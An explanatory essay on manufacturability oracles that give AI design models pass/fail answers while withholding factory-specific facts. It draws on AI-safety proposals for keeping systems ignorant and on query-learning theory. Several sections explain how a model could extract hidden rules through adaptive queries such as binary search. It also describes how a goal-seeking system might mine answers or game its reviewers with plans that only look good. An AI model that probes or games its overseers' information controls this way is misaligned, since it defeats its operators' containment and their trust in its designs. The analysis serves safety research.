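# Manufacturability Oracles for Design Models and the Information They Leak

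## What a manufacturability oracle is and why a design model would be kept ignorant

A manufacturability oracle is a person or program that tells a design model only whether a factory could build a proposed part, or at what cost. The design model is an AI system that proposes parts. Its developers try to keep it ignorant of institutional information, meaning facts about particular factories, suppliers, stocks, prices, lead times and regulations, as opposed to physics and geometry. The aim is to get buildable designs from a system that knows very little about where people will build them. Nobody appears to have tested the whole arrangement, but its pieces come from published AI safety proposals and from tools that engineers use every day.

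Suppose the design model submits an L-shaped steel bracket, folded from 2 mm sheet with an inside bend radius of 1 mm, and the oracle returns "fail". The model changes only the radius, to 3 mm, and resubmits the bracket. This time the oracle returns "pass". Each submission is a query, and the record of all the queries and answers that the model has seen is the transcript. The oracle decides by a rule set, a list of limits and conditions that the model never sees. From these two answers, the model can still infer that some limit on the radius lies between 1 mm and 3 mm.

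It is harder to say whether the design model has learned anything about an institution. SOLIDWORKS's *Bend Radii*, a help page for a computer-aided design (CAD) program, recommends an inside radius greater than the thickness of the sheet, because too severe a bend might crack the material. The bracket may have failed for that reason, which is a fact about steel, or because the workshop owns no tool with a 1 mm tip, which is a fact about the workshop. The oracle answers "fail" in both cases. Leakage is how much the design model learns about institutional information from the transcript, measured in bits.

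Several existing tools serve as manufacturability oracles, though they all reveal more than a verdict. SOLIDWORKS's *Validating Parts* describes DFMXpress, a checker that sorts its rules into failed and passed, explains each failure and highlights the spot on the model. Protolabs' *Get Fast Sheet Metal Quotes with Design Feedback* describes an instant-quote service that usually returns a price, a lead time and design advisories within minutes of a customer uploading a CAD file. The same page gives the range of sheet thicknesses in stock (0.024 to 0.250 inch). Xometry provides similar quotes on behalf of more than 4,500 manufacturers. Chip designers run a design rule check, a program that tests a layout against the chip factory's geometric rules, such as the minimum width of a wire, and reports the violations.

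Researchers have also run the bracket exchange more or less as described, with a score instead of a verdict. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles* (2026), they built a part with at least one mistake of every major kind. Their assessment model gave it a 0.004 probability of being manufacturable. A revised version reached 0.130, which was still a failure, and they continued correcting it.

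Human designers often have a similar gap in their knowledge. *BenDFM* (Ballegeer and Benoit, 2026) cites interviews in which design engineers for bent sheet metal had trouble judging whether a workshop could make their parts, while the software that would have helped them was usually in the manufacturing department. Companies treat this gap as a communication failure and try to fix it, but the AI safety literature gives reasons to create one on purpose.

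### The safety motive

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2015) considers a situation in which AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, developers cannot read what the systems contain, commercial pressure ensures that someone will use them, and no full solution to the dangers exists. He proposes separating the ability to learn from knowledge. An AI system first rewrites itself as the smallest program that can still learn (MDL stands for minimum description length), which removes most of the facts it held. Developers then teach this program only what a job requires and track what they teach it, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. Under a checkpoint/restart policy, they return the system to a fixed earlier state before each new task so that it does not accumulate information from earlier tasks.

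The safety gain depends on the claim that any specific plan for acting on the outside world must contain many contingent facts, which could have been otherwise and which reasoning alone cannot supply. Drexler notes, for example, that a learner without data cannot guess whether its vocabulary should be Chinese, English or Klingon. A factory's price list seems to be the same kind of information. Drexler argues that a system without such facts can still be very good at engineering but would have little to build a dangerous plan from.

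His appendix applies this to an engineering system. One program talks and sketches with the user, and another turns the request into a formal, essentially physical description. Design generators propose candidates from that description, and separate design evaluators test and score them against physical constraints and performance criteria. A manufacturability oracle is an evaluator that also tests designs against a factory's limits. Drexler's evaluators can get their answers from simulation, but a factory's limits are among the facts about the world that metering should withhold, and every answer based on them reveals a little about them.

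Drexler recognizes part of the difficulty. Metering has to cover what a system can infer as well as what its developers tell it, and he concedes that for informal knowledge of the world, the extent of inference "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". He also grants that a system built to his template could still pose unacceptable risks, because reasoning from ends to means is a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning.

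Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue for a narrower kind of ignorance, in which an AI system knows little about human beings. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network and people review the plan before building it. If the system has a model of what reviewers approve of, it may produce a bad plan that looks good when such a plan is easier to find than a good one. They compare this to a student who prepares from past tests instead of from the material. The reviewers' approval is better evidence that the plan is good when the system knows little about them. They add that a buggy system is more dangerous if it understands people, because it can then manipulate them.

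The point about audits applies fairly well to factories. A design model that has worked out the oracle's rules can fit its parts to them even where they are wrong, producing false passes, which are designs that the oracle approves but no factory can build. This is an engineering reason to hide the rules, separate from any fear of what the model might do with them. However, Kumar and Garrabrant do not think the model's ignorance can be complete. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about the people who set it, and a transit network is obviously for human passengers. Similarly, a bracket with holes spaced in inches hints at where its customer lives.

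*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls this approach STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it thinks about nothing outside that sandbox. Hubinger notes that a model that meets this condition could still create other models that think about things outside the sandbox. He also questions how widely useful such a system would be. An oracle is one way to make it more useful, because it can convey the requirements of real factories one word at a time while the model works only on engineering problems.

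The most direct objection to keeping a design model ignorant of humans is that its developer must give up much of the oversight of its reasoning. People who supervise how a system reasons must give it feedback on its reasoning, and that feedback teaches the system about them. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed this objection with Garrabrant in a public conversation in 2021. Shah thought oversight was far more likely than ignorance to lead to safety. Garrabrant accepted that oversight teaches a system about its overseers but was much more pessimistic about whether oversight would work. They agreed that feedback on results can be nearly free of information about humans, while feedback on the process of reasoning probably cannot. Shah guessed that process feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though he admitted to making up the number.

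A manufacturability oracle looks good by that standard because it judges only results, but the standard was made for information about humans. When the aim is to hide the factory, the results themselves leak information about it. Shah also worried about systems far beyond human ability. If such a system had goals and wanted resources, it would have a reason to learn about the outside world, and it could do so quickly. It would then have a reason to mine the oracle's answers for information.

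### What current models already know

None of this can make a current general-purpose model ignorant, because these models already know a lot about manufacturing. In the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), frontier models failed fewer than 1% of the questions, and nearly all models scored highest in industrial engineering, though design questions were the hardest type. On the long practical tasks of *OWE-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came first in physical engineering, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 57.3%. A developer could also train a model on the source material. *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes all of its 43,282 questions, which cover seven industries, from public standards, papers and textbooks.

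These models can also use a separate evaluator in the way Drexler sketched. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts with more than a thousand CAD parameters and nonlinear simulations* (2026), a general-purpose language model redesigned a magnesium stent using at most fifteen simulations. It lowered the strain measure by a third, and the model calls cost $19. The simulator tested only physics, so the model received no institutional information from it.

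Models' knowledge of particular machines has been less complete. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested six models from before the current generation, and the best scored 21.5% on diagnosing a machine's faults and prescribing a repair. An oracle attached to one of today's models might still keep a private workshop's tool list or this week's prices from it, if those never reached public text. The oracle cannot withhold general knowledge of how factories work, because the model already has it. The full scheme therefore matters for a model that developers train without that knowledge, and whether they could do so is an open question.

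Filtering the training data is the obvious way to keep a model ignorant of a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from language models' training data token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in compute. The effect grew with model size.

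Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, show how such ignorance can break down. They trained chess models on games in which no check occurs. At the first check of an unfamiliar game, these models still ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models, so they had inferred most of what makes a reply good. They were much worse at following the rule that a check must be answered. One model trained without the replies to check put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. When the researchers restored the missing examples, models learned the rule with less than 1% of the data they would have needed from scratch, or 3.1–7.5% counting the preparatory steps before the examples came back. A scrambled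 rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the true one.

The analogy between chess and sheet metal is loose, but it lends some support to Drexler's worry about inference. A model without manufacturing data might work out the sensible parts of a rule set from mechanics, and might need very few examples to learn the rest. It should learn the arbitrary parts, such as which thicknesses a workshop stocks, more slowly, because they resemble the scrambled rule. Every answer from an oracle supplies examples of both.

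### Bits, entropy and mutual information

To say how much a transcript gives away, one needs a unit. A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss, or in the answer to any yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a thing X before learning it. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)),

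which is the average, over all outcomes, of how surprising each one would be. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because the result is seldom news. A fair die has six equally likely faces and so an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.585 bits.

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing, Y, reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

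where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Suppose someone rolls a die out of sight and reports only whether the face is even or odd. Three faces remain possible, which leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, so the report carried exactly 1 bit. Now suppose the report answers the question "is it a six?" A "yes" settles everything and is worth 2.585 bits, but it comes only once in six rolls. A "no" leaves five faces and is worth 0.263 bits. The average is 0.65 bits. A yes-or-no answer can never carry more than 1 bit on average, and it carries less when the listener could mostly guess it. The toss of a coin in another room has zero mutual information with the die.

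Opposite faces of a standard die add up to seven, so anyone told the top face can also infer the bottom one. Similarly, an answer about a bend radius can reveal information about which press a workshop owns, and through the press, about its supplier. How much an answer reveals depends on what information the recipient already has. Someone who has already seen the die learns nothing from being told the top face, and a "fail" gives less new information to a general-purpose model that has read the supplier's catalogue than to one that hasn't.

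If R is the institutional information and T is the transcript, leakage is I(R;T), the number of bits by which the transcript reduces the design model's uncertainty about R. This measure does not account for how important each bit is. One bit about whether a factory may export to a certain country could matter more than twenty bits about its drill sizes.

The scheme's value depends on how large I(R;T) is for a transcript long enough to yield a good design, and on whether the oracle's operators can bound it in advance, whatever the model asks. Counting the possible answers gives a crude upper bound, but this bound rises with every query, and design models may need many queries. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026), the coding agents Codex and Claude Code made 400 first attempts at engineering parts, and none met every requirement. After one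 round of feedback from a simulator, one of the 400 revised designs met every requirement, and further rounds brought further gains.

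## What determines whether a part can be made

The 1 mm bracket might fail because steel cracks or because a workshop lacks a tool. Only the second reason is institutional, so how much the oracle leaks depends on how often institutional reasons determine its answers. Ballegeer and Benoit's taxonomy offers a way to sort these reasons. They drew it up because researchers had been training models on labels that were all called "manufacturability" but meant quite different things.

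Manufacturability labels can be classified in two ways. A label can describe feasibility, which is whether a process can produce the part at all, or complexity, which is how much time, money or handling the part takes. It can also depend only on the part's shape or be configuration-dependent, meaning that the answer would change with another workshop's machines, tools or settings. Together, these distinctions give four types of label.

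A cavity sealed inside a milled block is a configuration-independent failure of feasibility because no cutter can reach it. An undercut, a recess beneath an overhang, can be a configuration-dependent failure because a three-axis milling machine may be unable to reach it when a five-axis machine can. The radius of a part's tightest inside corner is a configuration-independent measure of complexity, since anyone with the CAD file can read it. Machining time and cost are configuration-dependent measures of complexity.

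### How a threshold brings in the workshop

A hole's depth-to-diameter ratio depends only on its geometry, so a hole 30 mm deep and 5 mm across has a ratio of 6 in any workshop. But as Ballegeer and Benoit point out, setting a maximum ratio requires an assumption about drills, which makes the pass or fail result configuration-dependent.

Published maximums for a hole's depth-to-diameter ratio differ widely. Balu, Ghadai and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Localized Geometric Features Using 3D-CNN*, trained a neural network to identify holes that are difficult to drill. They labeled a hole manufacturable only if its ratio was below 5, or below 10 if it went right through the block, because a machinist can drill a through hole from both sides. They described the limit of 5 as generic and applicable to all materials. *How to design parts for CNC machining*, a guide from the online machining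 service Hubs, recommends a maximum of 4, lists 10 as typical and 40 as feasible, and states that the industry has no specific common standards. *Choice of method*, a guide from the steelmaker SSAB, gives hole depths of 3 to 5 diameters for common short-hole drills and 150 diameters for the most extreme methods.

The limits also change as tools improve. Sandvik Coromant (2019) announced the first indexable drill (one with replaceable cutting inserts) that could drill to a depth of 7 times its diameter. A workshop that relied on indexable drills could then accept holes it had previously turned away.

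The 30 mm hole comes from a real part, the test piece in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles*. It was the last remaining fault, with a score of 0.130. The researchers shortened the hole to 20 mm, which raised the score to 0.769, and machined the part successfully. They acknowledged that drilling the original hole was technically possible but went against recommended practice. An oracle that used Hubs' typical limit would have passed the original hole.

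The earlier faults in the same part had other causes. Its pocket had sharp inside corners, which a rotating cutter cannot produce, though a machine that erodes metal with electric sparks could have. Once the researchers had rounded the corners to 2.5 mm, the pocket was too deep for any standard cutter that would fit them. A specialized tool might have worked, but the researchers had deliberately based their training labels on the range of commercially available tools. The next version had a wall only 1 mm thick, and it came out badly distorted when they machined it anyway. The size of the raw stock prevented them from widening the block, so they moved the pocket. A pass/fail oracle would have returned "fail" for each of these faults.

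Not all configuration-dependent answers point to a particular workshop. If nearly every workshop buys the same standard drills, a "fail" for a very deep hole mostly gives information about the trade, so someone who knows the trade learns little from it. A limit that varies between workshops can reveal more. Ballegeer and Benoit suggest measuring the proportion of configurations under which a part is manufacturable, which would capture this difference.

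### Learning a workshop's tools from labeled parts

Ballegeer and Benoit built BenDFM, a dataset of 20,000 simulated sheet-metal parts, to see how well models can learn each kind of label. They had to simulate the parts because companies rarely keep designs that failed. Their program starts with a flat sheet and adds flanges (folded sections) one at a time, with random angles and radii.

Workshops usually fold sheet metal on a press brake, which uses a punch to push the sheet into a groove in a die. The part can hit these tools as it folds. *Design Considerations When Planning Sheet Metal Bends*, a guide from the online fabrication service SendCutSend, gives the example of a U-shaped channel with sides so tall that the first hits the punch while the machine folds the second. It recommends making the base at least twice as long as each side.

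Ballegeer and Benoit tested for such collisions with one fixed punch and die. They simulated each fold in steps of 5 degrees, with the tools at the left, center and right of the bend line, and recorded a collision only if one occurred at all three positions. They ran the test on the complete part, so a flange added late could obstruct an earlier fold. They also unfolded each part to see whether its flat pattern overlapped itself, which would make it impossible to cut from a single sheet.

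They then trained two neural networks. UV-Net represents a part as a graph of connected faces, and PointNext represents it as 1,024 points on its surface. The table gives the share of parts classified correctly for the two feasibility labels and the average percentage error for the two complexity labels. The baseline guesses at random on feasibility and always predicts the average on complexity.

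| Label | Kind | UV-Net | PointNext | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pattern overlaps | Feasibility, configuration-independent | 81.8% correct | 76.1% correct | 50% correct |
| Part hits a tool | Feasibility, configuration-dependent | 76.1% correct | 73.8% correct | 50% correct |
| Area of sheet needed | Complexity, configuration-independent | 5.9% error | 8.3% error | 46.0% error |
| Times the part must be flipped | Complexity, configuration-dependent | 35.5% error | 39.3% error | 67.7% error |

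Both networks did worse on the configuration-dependent labels, but other differences complicate the comparison. The collision test used 14,000 parts with two to eight bends, while the overlap test used 6,000 parts with seven to ten. The number of flips depends on the order of the bends, which the networks were not given. Parts also average only 1.37 flips, so an error of one flip is a large percentage error. Even in absolute terms, though, UV-Net reduced the baseline's error by 84% for sheet area and only 45% for flips.

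An oracle may still reveal facts about a workshop even though they are harder to learn. These networks learned from fixed data and chose no queries, whereas a design model can change one dimension at a time until the answer flips. They also started with no knowledge of how bending works. BenDFM describes the punch and die with four numbers. A model that could simulate a fold could try many values for those numbers and reject any that were inconsistent with the labels. The roughly 11,200 parts in the training set would probably be enough to identify the values with little uncertainty. The labels contained the information, and the networks' errors reflect how poorly they extracted it.

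The scores could also overstate what the networks learned about the tools. A part crowded with flanges will hit almost any punch, so a network can predict many collisions without inferring anything about the specific punch being used. Training on one set of tools and testing on another would help settle this, but Ballegeer and Benoit leave that for future work.

### One bracket from physics to regulation

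The taxonomy mostly covers machines and tools, but whether a factory can actually make a part also depends on what it can buy, at what price, and what the law allows. Any of these factors can prevent it from making the 2 mm steel bracket.

The most basic limits are physical. Steel bent to an inside radius of 1 mm may crack, and a "fail" for that reason would apply everywhere.

The bending process also limits what can be made. Suppose the radius is now 3 mm but one leg of the L is short. The sheet has to rest on both sides of the die's channel while the punch pushes it down. According to The Fabricator, a trade magazine, the channel is usually 5 to 8 times as wide as the sheet is thick. If it is 5 times as wide, the sheet needs about 6 times its thickness to bridge it safely. Half of that length is on each side of the bend, so the shortest possible leg is about 3 times the thickness, or 6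 mm for this 2 mm sheet. If the leg is 4 mm, a "fail" reflects a limit of press brakes in general.

With a leg of 8 mm, the answer depends on the workshop's tools. The bracket fits the narrow die, but by the same reasoning, a die 8 times as wide as the sheet is thick requires a leg of at least 9 mm. A "fail" now suggests that the workshop doesn't have the narrow die, so this is the first case in which the answer reveals something about an institution.

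Every workshop has limits like this. Protolabs' *Design for Sheet Metal Fabrication Toolkit* lists twelve bend radii that the company has tools for, from 0.01 to 1 inch. SendCutSend limits most flat parts to 44 by 30 inches because of the size of its press brake. For a threaded hole in the bracket, Protolabs' *Design Guidelines* lists M2 to M12 as the metric threads its automated milling factory currently supports. These companies publish their limits, but many workshops don't.

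A workshop with the right die may still be unable to make a part because it has no metal. In IndustryWeek's *Buyers of Metal Are Prioritizing Certainty Over Price* (2026), the head of the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs said in October that customers now cared more about having steel than about negotiating its price. The head of Alcoa said that most of its aluminum products were "sold out or tightly committed". An aluminum version of the bracket could therefore fail a manufacturability check that month and pass in the spring, even if the workshop had the same machines.

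What a workshop can make also depends on the supply of cutting tools. Wood Industry's *Tungsten Supply Tightness Raises Tooling Cost Risks* reports that Chinese export controls have tightened the supply of tungsten, which is used in carbide drills and cutters, and warns of longer waits for specialty tools. American Machinist's *Cutting Tool Demand Up Nearly 30%* (2026), which covers sales through September, reports that carbide costs had eased but availability was still uncertain. The largest depth-to-diameter ratio that a workshop accepts may therefore depend temporarily on whether a shipment of drills has arrived.

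Prices and lead times matter if the oracle checks parts against a budget or a deadline. Steel in the US cost $1,255 a short ton in October, about two-thirds more than in Europe and nearly three times as much as in China, according to LB.ua's *Ціни на сталь у США досягли чотирирічного максимуму через вплив тарифів Трампа* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A bracket cut from a 100 by 150 mm piece of 2 mm sheet weighs about 235 grams, so its steel costs 33 cents at the US price and 11 or 12 cents at the Chinese one. The difference is too small to justify rejecting a single bracket, but it comes to roughly $20,000 on an order of 100,000. Protolabs marks only four of its twelve radii as good choices when lead time is a priority. The bracket's 3 mm radius is close to one of them (0.12 inches), but a bracket with the next radius up might be rejected on lead time alone.

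Many apparent limits on what can be made are matters of cost. Protolabs has tools in two radii for pressing gussets, or stiffening ribs, into a bend, and will make a tool for another radius for a charge. Whether the oracle passes a bracket that needs a different radius therefore depends on whether someone is willing to pay that charge. Whether the oracle reports a cost or a verdict also affects leakage.

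Regulation often acts through price as well. Since April, the US has charged a 50% duty on the full customs value of imported steel articles, according to US Metal News' *Higher Metal Prices Are Showing Up in Third-Quarter Results* (2026), a press-release commentary. If the bracket counts as a steel article and enters the country at $2, the duty adds $1. Other rules restrict materials by origin. American Machinist's *Tooling Shipments Continue to Rise* (2026) mentions a US deadline of January 1, 2027, for defense contractors that source tungsten powder and heavy alloys from countries such as China and Russia. After that date, a bracket with a tungsten counterweight might fail a check it had passed a month earlier, but only for a defense contractor, so the answer would hint at who the customer is.

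The oracle returns the same word in all these cases, but this gives the institution little protection against a model that is good at engineering, because the model can work out the physics and the process for itself. If it finds no problem with either and the bracket still fails, the reason must lie with the tools, the supplies, the budget or the law. A better engineer can therefore learn more about the factory from the same transcript. The model also learns from a "pass", which means that the bracket cleared every layer the oracle checks.

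### Choosing what the oracle checks

The operators' first control on leakage is choosing which layers the oracle checks. If it checks only geometry and physics, its answers are the same for every factory, so the leakage is zero, provided that the queries themselves don't depend on the factory.

In practice, a little information can still leak. An oracle that checks for bending faults reveals that somebody plans to bend metal. Limits that appear geometric may also come from one institution's experience. The network that Balu and colleagues trained takes only shapes as input, and their limit of 5 diameters is a general rule, but they suggest that a company could train the same network on records of its own past attempts. The input would still be only shapes, but the answers would reflect that company's experience. Operators have to know where each limit came from before they can call a check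 geometric.

A purely geometric oracle misses most of what goes wrong. Ballegeer and Benoit say that geometric feasibility checks catch only severe design flaws. For example, a test for overlapping flat patterns would pass every version of the bracket described above, including the one that cracks.

Operators could compromise by using limits that almost any workshop could meet, such as Hubs' recommended hole depth of 4 diameters. The oracle's answers would then reflect the trade in general rather than the customer's own workshop, but it would reject some parts that the workshop could have made. Operators could also keep the most sensitive layers, such as suppliers and export rules, out of the oracle and have a person check them once the design is finished. That check leaks nothing to the design model as long as the result never reaches the model. But if the part fails, the operators must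 either abandon the design or send it back, which would reveal the failure to the model.

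## How pass/fail answers reveal hidden limits

Suppose a workshop can machine walls as thin as 0.8 mm, but the design model starts with only a range for this limit, 0 to 5 mm. It submits a part with a 2.5 mm wall, in the middle of that range, and the oracle returns "pass", so the limit is at most 2.5 mm. The model then tries 1.25 mm, which passes, and 0.625 mm, which fails, so the limit is between those two values. If the model keeps testing the middle of the remaining range, ten queries in total narrow the limit to between 0.796 and 0.801 mm.

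Computer scientists call this method binary search. It is fast because, given the model's information, a pass and a fail are equally likely on each query, so every answer provides a full bit. Ten bits distinguish 1,024 possibilities, which is enough to narrow a 5 mm range to about 0.0049 mm. A model needs fewer queries if it has information about how workshops set their limits. For example, if the limit must be one of ten round numbers, such as 0.5, 0.8 or 1 mm, four queries are enough to identify it.

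A real rule set has many limits. Finding forty independent limits to the same relative precision takes about 400 queries. The model must also start from a passing design and be able to change one dimension without affecting the others, so that a "fail" has only one possible cause.

Some limits involve two dimensions. SendCutSend, for example, advises making the base of a U-shaped channel at least twice as long as each side. A model that varied only the side height, on a channel with a 40 mm base, would find a limit of 20 mm, which it might wrongly apply to every channel. A second search with a different base would reveal the mistake. If the model treated the rule as a straight line, those two searches would be enough to determine it.

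### Why the first pass can be expensive

The model learns much less from each answer before it has a passing design. A part passes only if it meets all forty limits, and a "fail" does not identify which limits the part broke. If the part has two faults and the model corrects one, the answer is still "fail", so the model gets no evidence of progress.

The number of queries needed to find a first passing design depends on how good the model's guesses are. If each of the forty dimensions has an independent 50% chance of meeting its limit, only about one design in a trillion passes, and the model has almost no chance of finding one by guessing. At 90%, about one design in 68 passes, and at 95%, about one in 8. General engineering knowledge can therefore save far more queries before the first pass than after it.

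The model can also choose cautious values, such as thick walls, wide radii and shallow holes. If each dimension has only a minimum or only a maximum, a cautious enough design passes immediately. But cautious values can conflict with each other or with the customer's needs. Thicker walls may require a larger block than the workshop stocks, or push the part over budget. If the workshop rejects the part because it cannot get the alloy, changing the shape won't help, but the model might still adjust dimensions that were already fine until it has used all the queries its operators allow.

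These failed attempts use up queries but leak little. If a model assigns a design a 1-in-68 chance of passing, a "fail" gives it only about 0.02 bits of information, because that result was likely. The first pass gives it about 6 bits. Operators could skip this stage by giving the model a part that the workshop already makes, but the part would reveal forty dimensions that the workshop can handle.

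### Easy and hard rules

Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) studies how many questions a learner needs to identify a hidden set exactly. In a membership query, the learner picks any item and asks whether it belongs to the set. For a manufacturability oracle, the items are designs and the hidden set contains every design the oracle would pass.

In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so distinguishing 1,024 of them takes at least ten queries. Binary search achieves this minimum, but some rules take far more queries to identify.

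Suppose a part can have any of ten optional features, such as a slot, a threaded hole or a bevel, and the workshop can make all but one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Identifying the exception takes the same ten bits as finding the wall limit, but it can take 1,023 queries. In Angluin's argument, an adversary answers "pass" to every query without having decided which combination is the exception. These answers are consistent with any untried combination being the exception, so each query eliminates only one possibility, and the model has to test all but the last. With k features, it can need 2ᵏ − 1 queries, which is more than a million for twenty features.

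When the workshop can make all but one of the 1,024 combinations, no query splits the possibilities in half. The first answer is almost certain to be "pass", so on average it carries only about 0.01 bits. The rule is hard to learn, but it barely affects the design work, because the model can get almost any part approved without discovering the exception. If the workshop can make only one of the combinations, the rule is equally hard to learn, and the model may never get a part approved.

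Real exceptions probably involve only two or three features, like the two tall sides that make a channel hit the punch, and are much easier to find. Suppose a design with twenty features fails, and removing a feature never makes a part harder to build. The model removes the features one at a time and restores any feature whose removal makes the part pass. After at most twenty queries, only the features that together cause the failure remain.

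Angluin proves that a learner can find every such combination this way with at most mn membership queries, where n is the number of features and m is the number of forbidden combinations. Each search must start from a new failing design. Angluin's learner gets one by proposing a complete rule set and receiving a counterexample if the rule set is wrong. Without counterexamples, the number of queries can again grow exponentially.

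A model gets a counterexample whenever a manufacturability oracle rejects a part that the model predicted would pass, even though the oracle does not judge proposed rule sets. Angluin also shows that random examples can replace the counterexamples if the learner only needs a rule that is rarely wrong about the items it is likely to encounter. A model that submits ordinary parts should therefore learn the rules that matter for those parts but may never learn the others.

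Most dimensions vary continuously, and yes-or-no answers are surprisingly powerful there. Lee, Sidford and Vempala (2017), in *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles*, assume that the permitted region is convex, which means that any design on the straight line between two passing designs also passes. The learner starts from a passing design with some room to change in every direction. It wants to minimize something it can calculate, such as weight, which must also be a convex function of the dimensions. Their algorithm gets close to the best permitted design with a number of queries on the order of

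n² · logᶜ(nR/εr),

where n is the number of dimensions, r is the distance that the first design can move in any direction and still pass, R is the radius of a ball around it that contains the whole region, ε is the allowed error and c is a constant. Earlier methods needed about n⁴·⁵ queries. For forty dimensions, n² is 1,600 and n⁴·⁵ is about 16 million, although the real counts also include the logarithms and constants.

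When a design fails, the algorithm takes several points near the known good design and draws a line from each, parallel to the line from the good design to the failed one. A binary search along each line finds where it leaves the permitted region. The algorithm uses the differences between these exit points to work out how the boundary tilts, then constructs a flat cut with the permitted region on one side. Each cut takes roughly n queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and about n cuts are enough to reach the optimum. If the oracle supplied the cut with every "fail", the model would need only about n queries in total.

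Many manufacturing limits fit this easy case. A minimum wall thickness, a maximum hole depth of 4 diameters and a base at least twice as long as the sides are all linear limits, and any set of linear limits defines a convex region. Lists of tools or stock sizes don't fit, because a workshop with Protolabs' twelve bend radii might accept two neighboring values and reject everything between them. A model given the twelve standard radii, but not told which ones a particular workshop has, would need twelve queries, one for each radius.

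Rules about suppliers, exports and customers look more like exceptions for particular combinations, so they are probably the hardest to learn from pass/fail answers alone. This judgment is based on published examples because there seems to be no survey of a real workshop's complete rule set.

A model can design a good part without learning every limit, because it needs to explore the boundary between passing and failing designs only near the best design. But the best design often lies on that boundary. If the model removes as much material as the oracle allows, the finished part's wall thickness will equal the workshop's minimum.

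### Choosing queries in advance

Binary search depends on adaptive querying, which means choosing each query based on earlier answers. If the model had to submit a fixed list of queries, it could not focus on the correct half of the range. It would need 999 queries instead of ten to find the wall limit to within 0.005 mm, one at every multiple of 0.005 mm between 0 and 5 mm. Ten evenly spaced queries would narrow the limit only to a range of about 0.45 mm.

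The model could also submit its queries in batches and see the answers after each one. A first batch of 31 evenly spaced thicknesses would narrow the limit to a range of 0.16 mm, and a second batch of 31 within that range would locate it to the required precision. Adapting even once therefore eliminates most of the extra queries.

| Batches | Total queries to find the limit to within 0.005 mm |
|---|---|
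| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 |

The 999 answers reveal no more than the ten do, because together the 999 mark only the point where "fail" changes to "pass", which is worth about ten bits. Ten queries fixed in advance reveal at most 3.5 bits about the limit, so operators can protect its exact value by making the model submit all its queries at once. This does less to reduce total leakage, because a model with a passing design could use its ten queries to test ten different limits once each and still learn up to ten bits.

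When a rule forbids only one combination, choosing the list of designs to test in advance makes no difference. Every answer is "pass" until the model finds that combination, so it has nothing to adapt to.

### How well language models choose queries

Any current model can write a binary search once it knows which dimension to vary. Discovering a rule without being told its form is harder. Most experiments on this skill used models that are now old.

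Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, mainly tested GPT-4o on three kinds of hidden system. The first was short programs that turned a list of integers into a single integer. The second was artificial languages, where GPT-4o could ask whether a string of letters was valid. The third was an economic formula, where it could ask which of two baskets of goods was worth more. The last two gave one-bit answers, like a pass/fail oracle.

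When the researchers supplied random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten. Bayesian inference, which reweights the candidate rules after each example, kept improving up to 100 examples. GPT-4o did better when it could also ask up to 50 queries of its own. It scored 51 out of 100 on the programs, 35 on the languages and 40 on the formula, using its best questioning strategy for each.

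When Geng and colleagues gave the data from these queries to the Bayesian programs, it was not generally more informative than random examples. GPT-4o learned less from reading the same queries and answers than from producing them, so part of the benefit came from testing its own guesses. Llama 3.3 gained little from reading GPT-4o's data.

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the ORACLE benchmark, which contains 96 hidden systems, including circuits, ciphers, programs and puzzles. A model usually had 10 or 20 turns to explore a system before predicting its behavior in new cases. Most systems returned more than one bit per query. Of the 19 models tested, all from mid-2025 or earlier, OpenAI's o3 did best, with over 70% accuracy on most of the easy systems and about 40% on the hard ones.

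They also tested whether models adapt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini explored circuits and ciphers, seeing either each answer immediately or all the answers at the end. Their accuracy was about the same either way, so they gained almost nothing from the chance to adapt. In the wall-thickness example, adapting locates the limit to within 0.005 mm instead of 0.45 mm.

Some of the models' queries were clearly wasteful. One message containing every letter is enough to reveal a simple substitution cipher, but leading models commonly used all their turns on single characters. It is less clear whether o4-mini wasted queries on a circuit with eight inputs. It mostly switched on one input at a time, which Yin and colleagues call inefficient. Their appendix recommends starting that way, but adds that a circuit may also need tests with several inputs on, and o4-mini had no turns left for those.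 A design model that varied one dimension at a time could also run out of queries and miss interactions between limits.

More queries helped more with some systems than with others. With 30 turns instead of 5, and two attempts allowed at each prediction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on easy circuits rose from 30% to 88%, while o3's accuracy on hard ciphers rose only from 11% to 19%.

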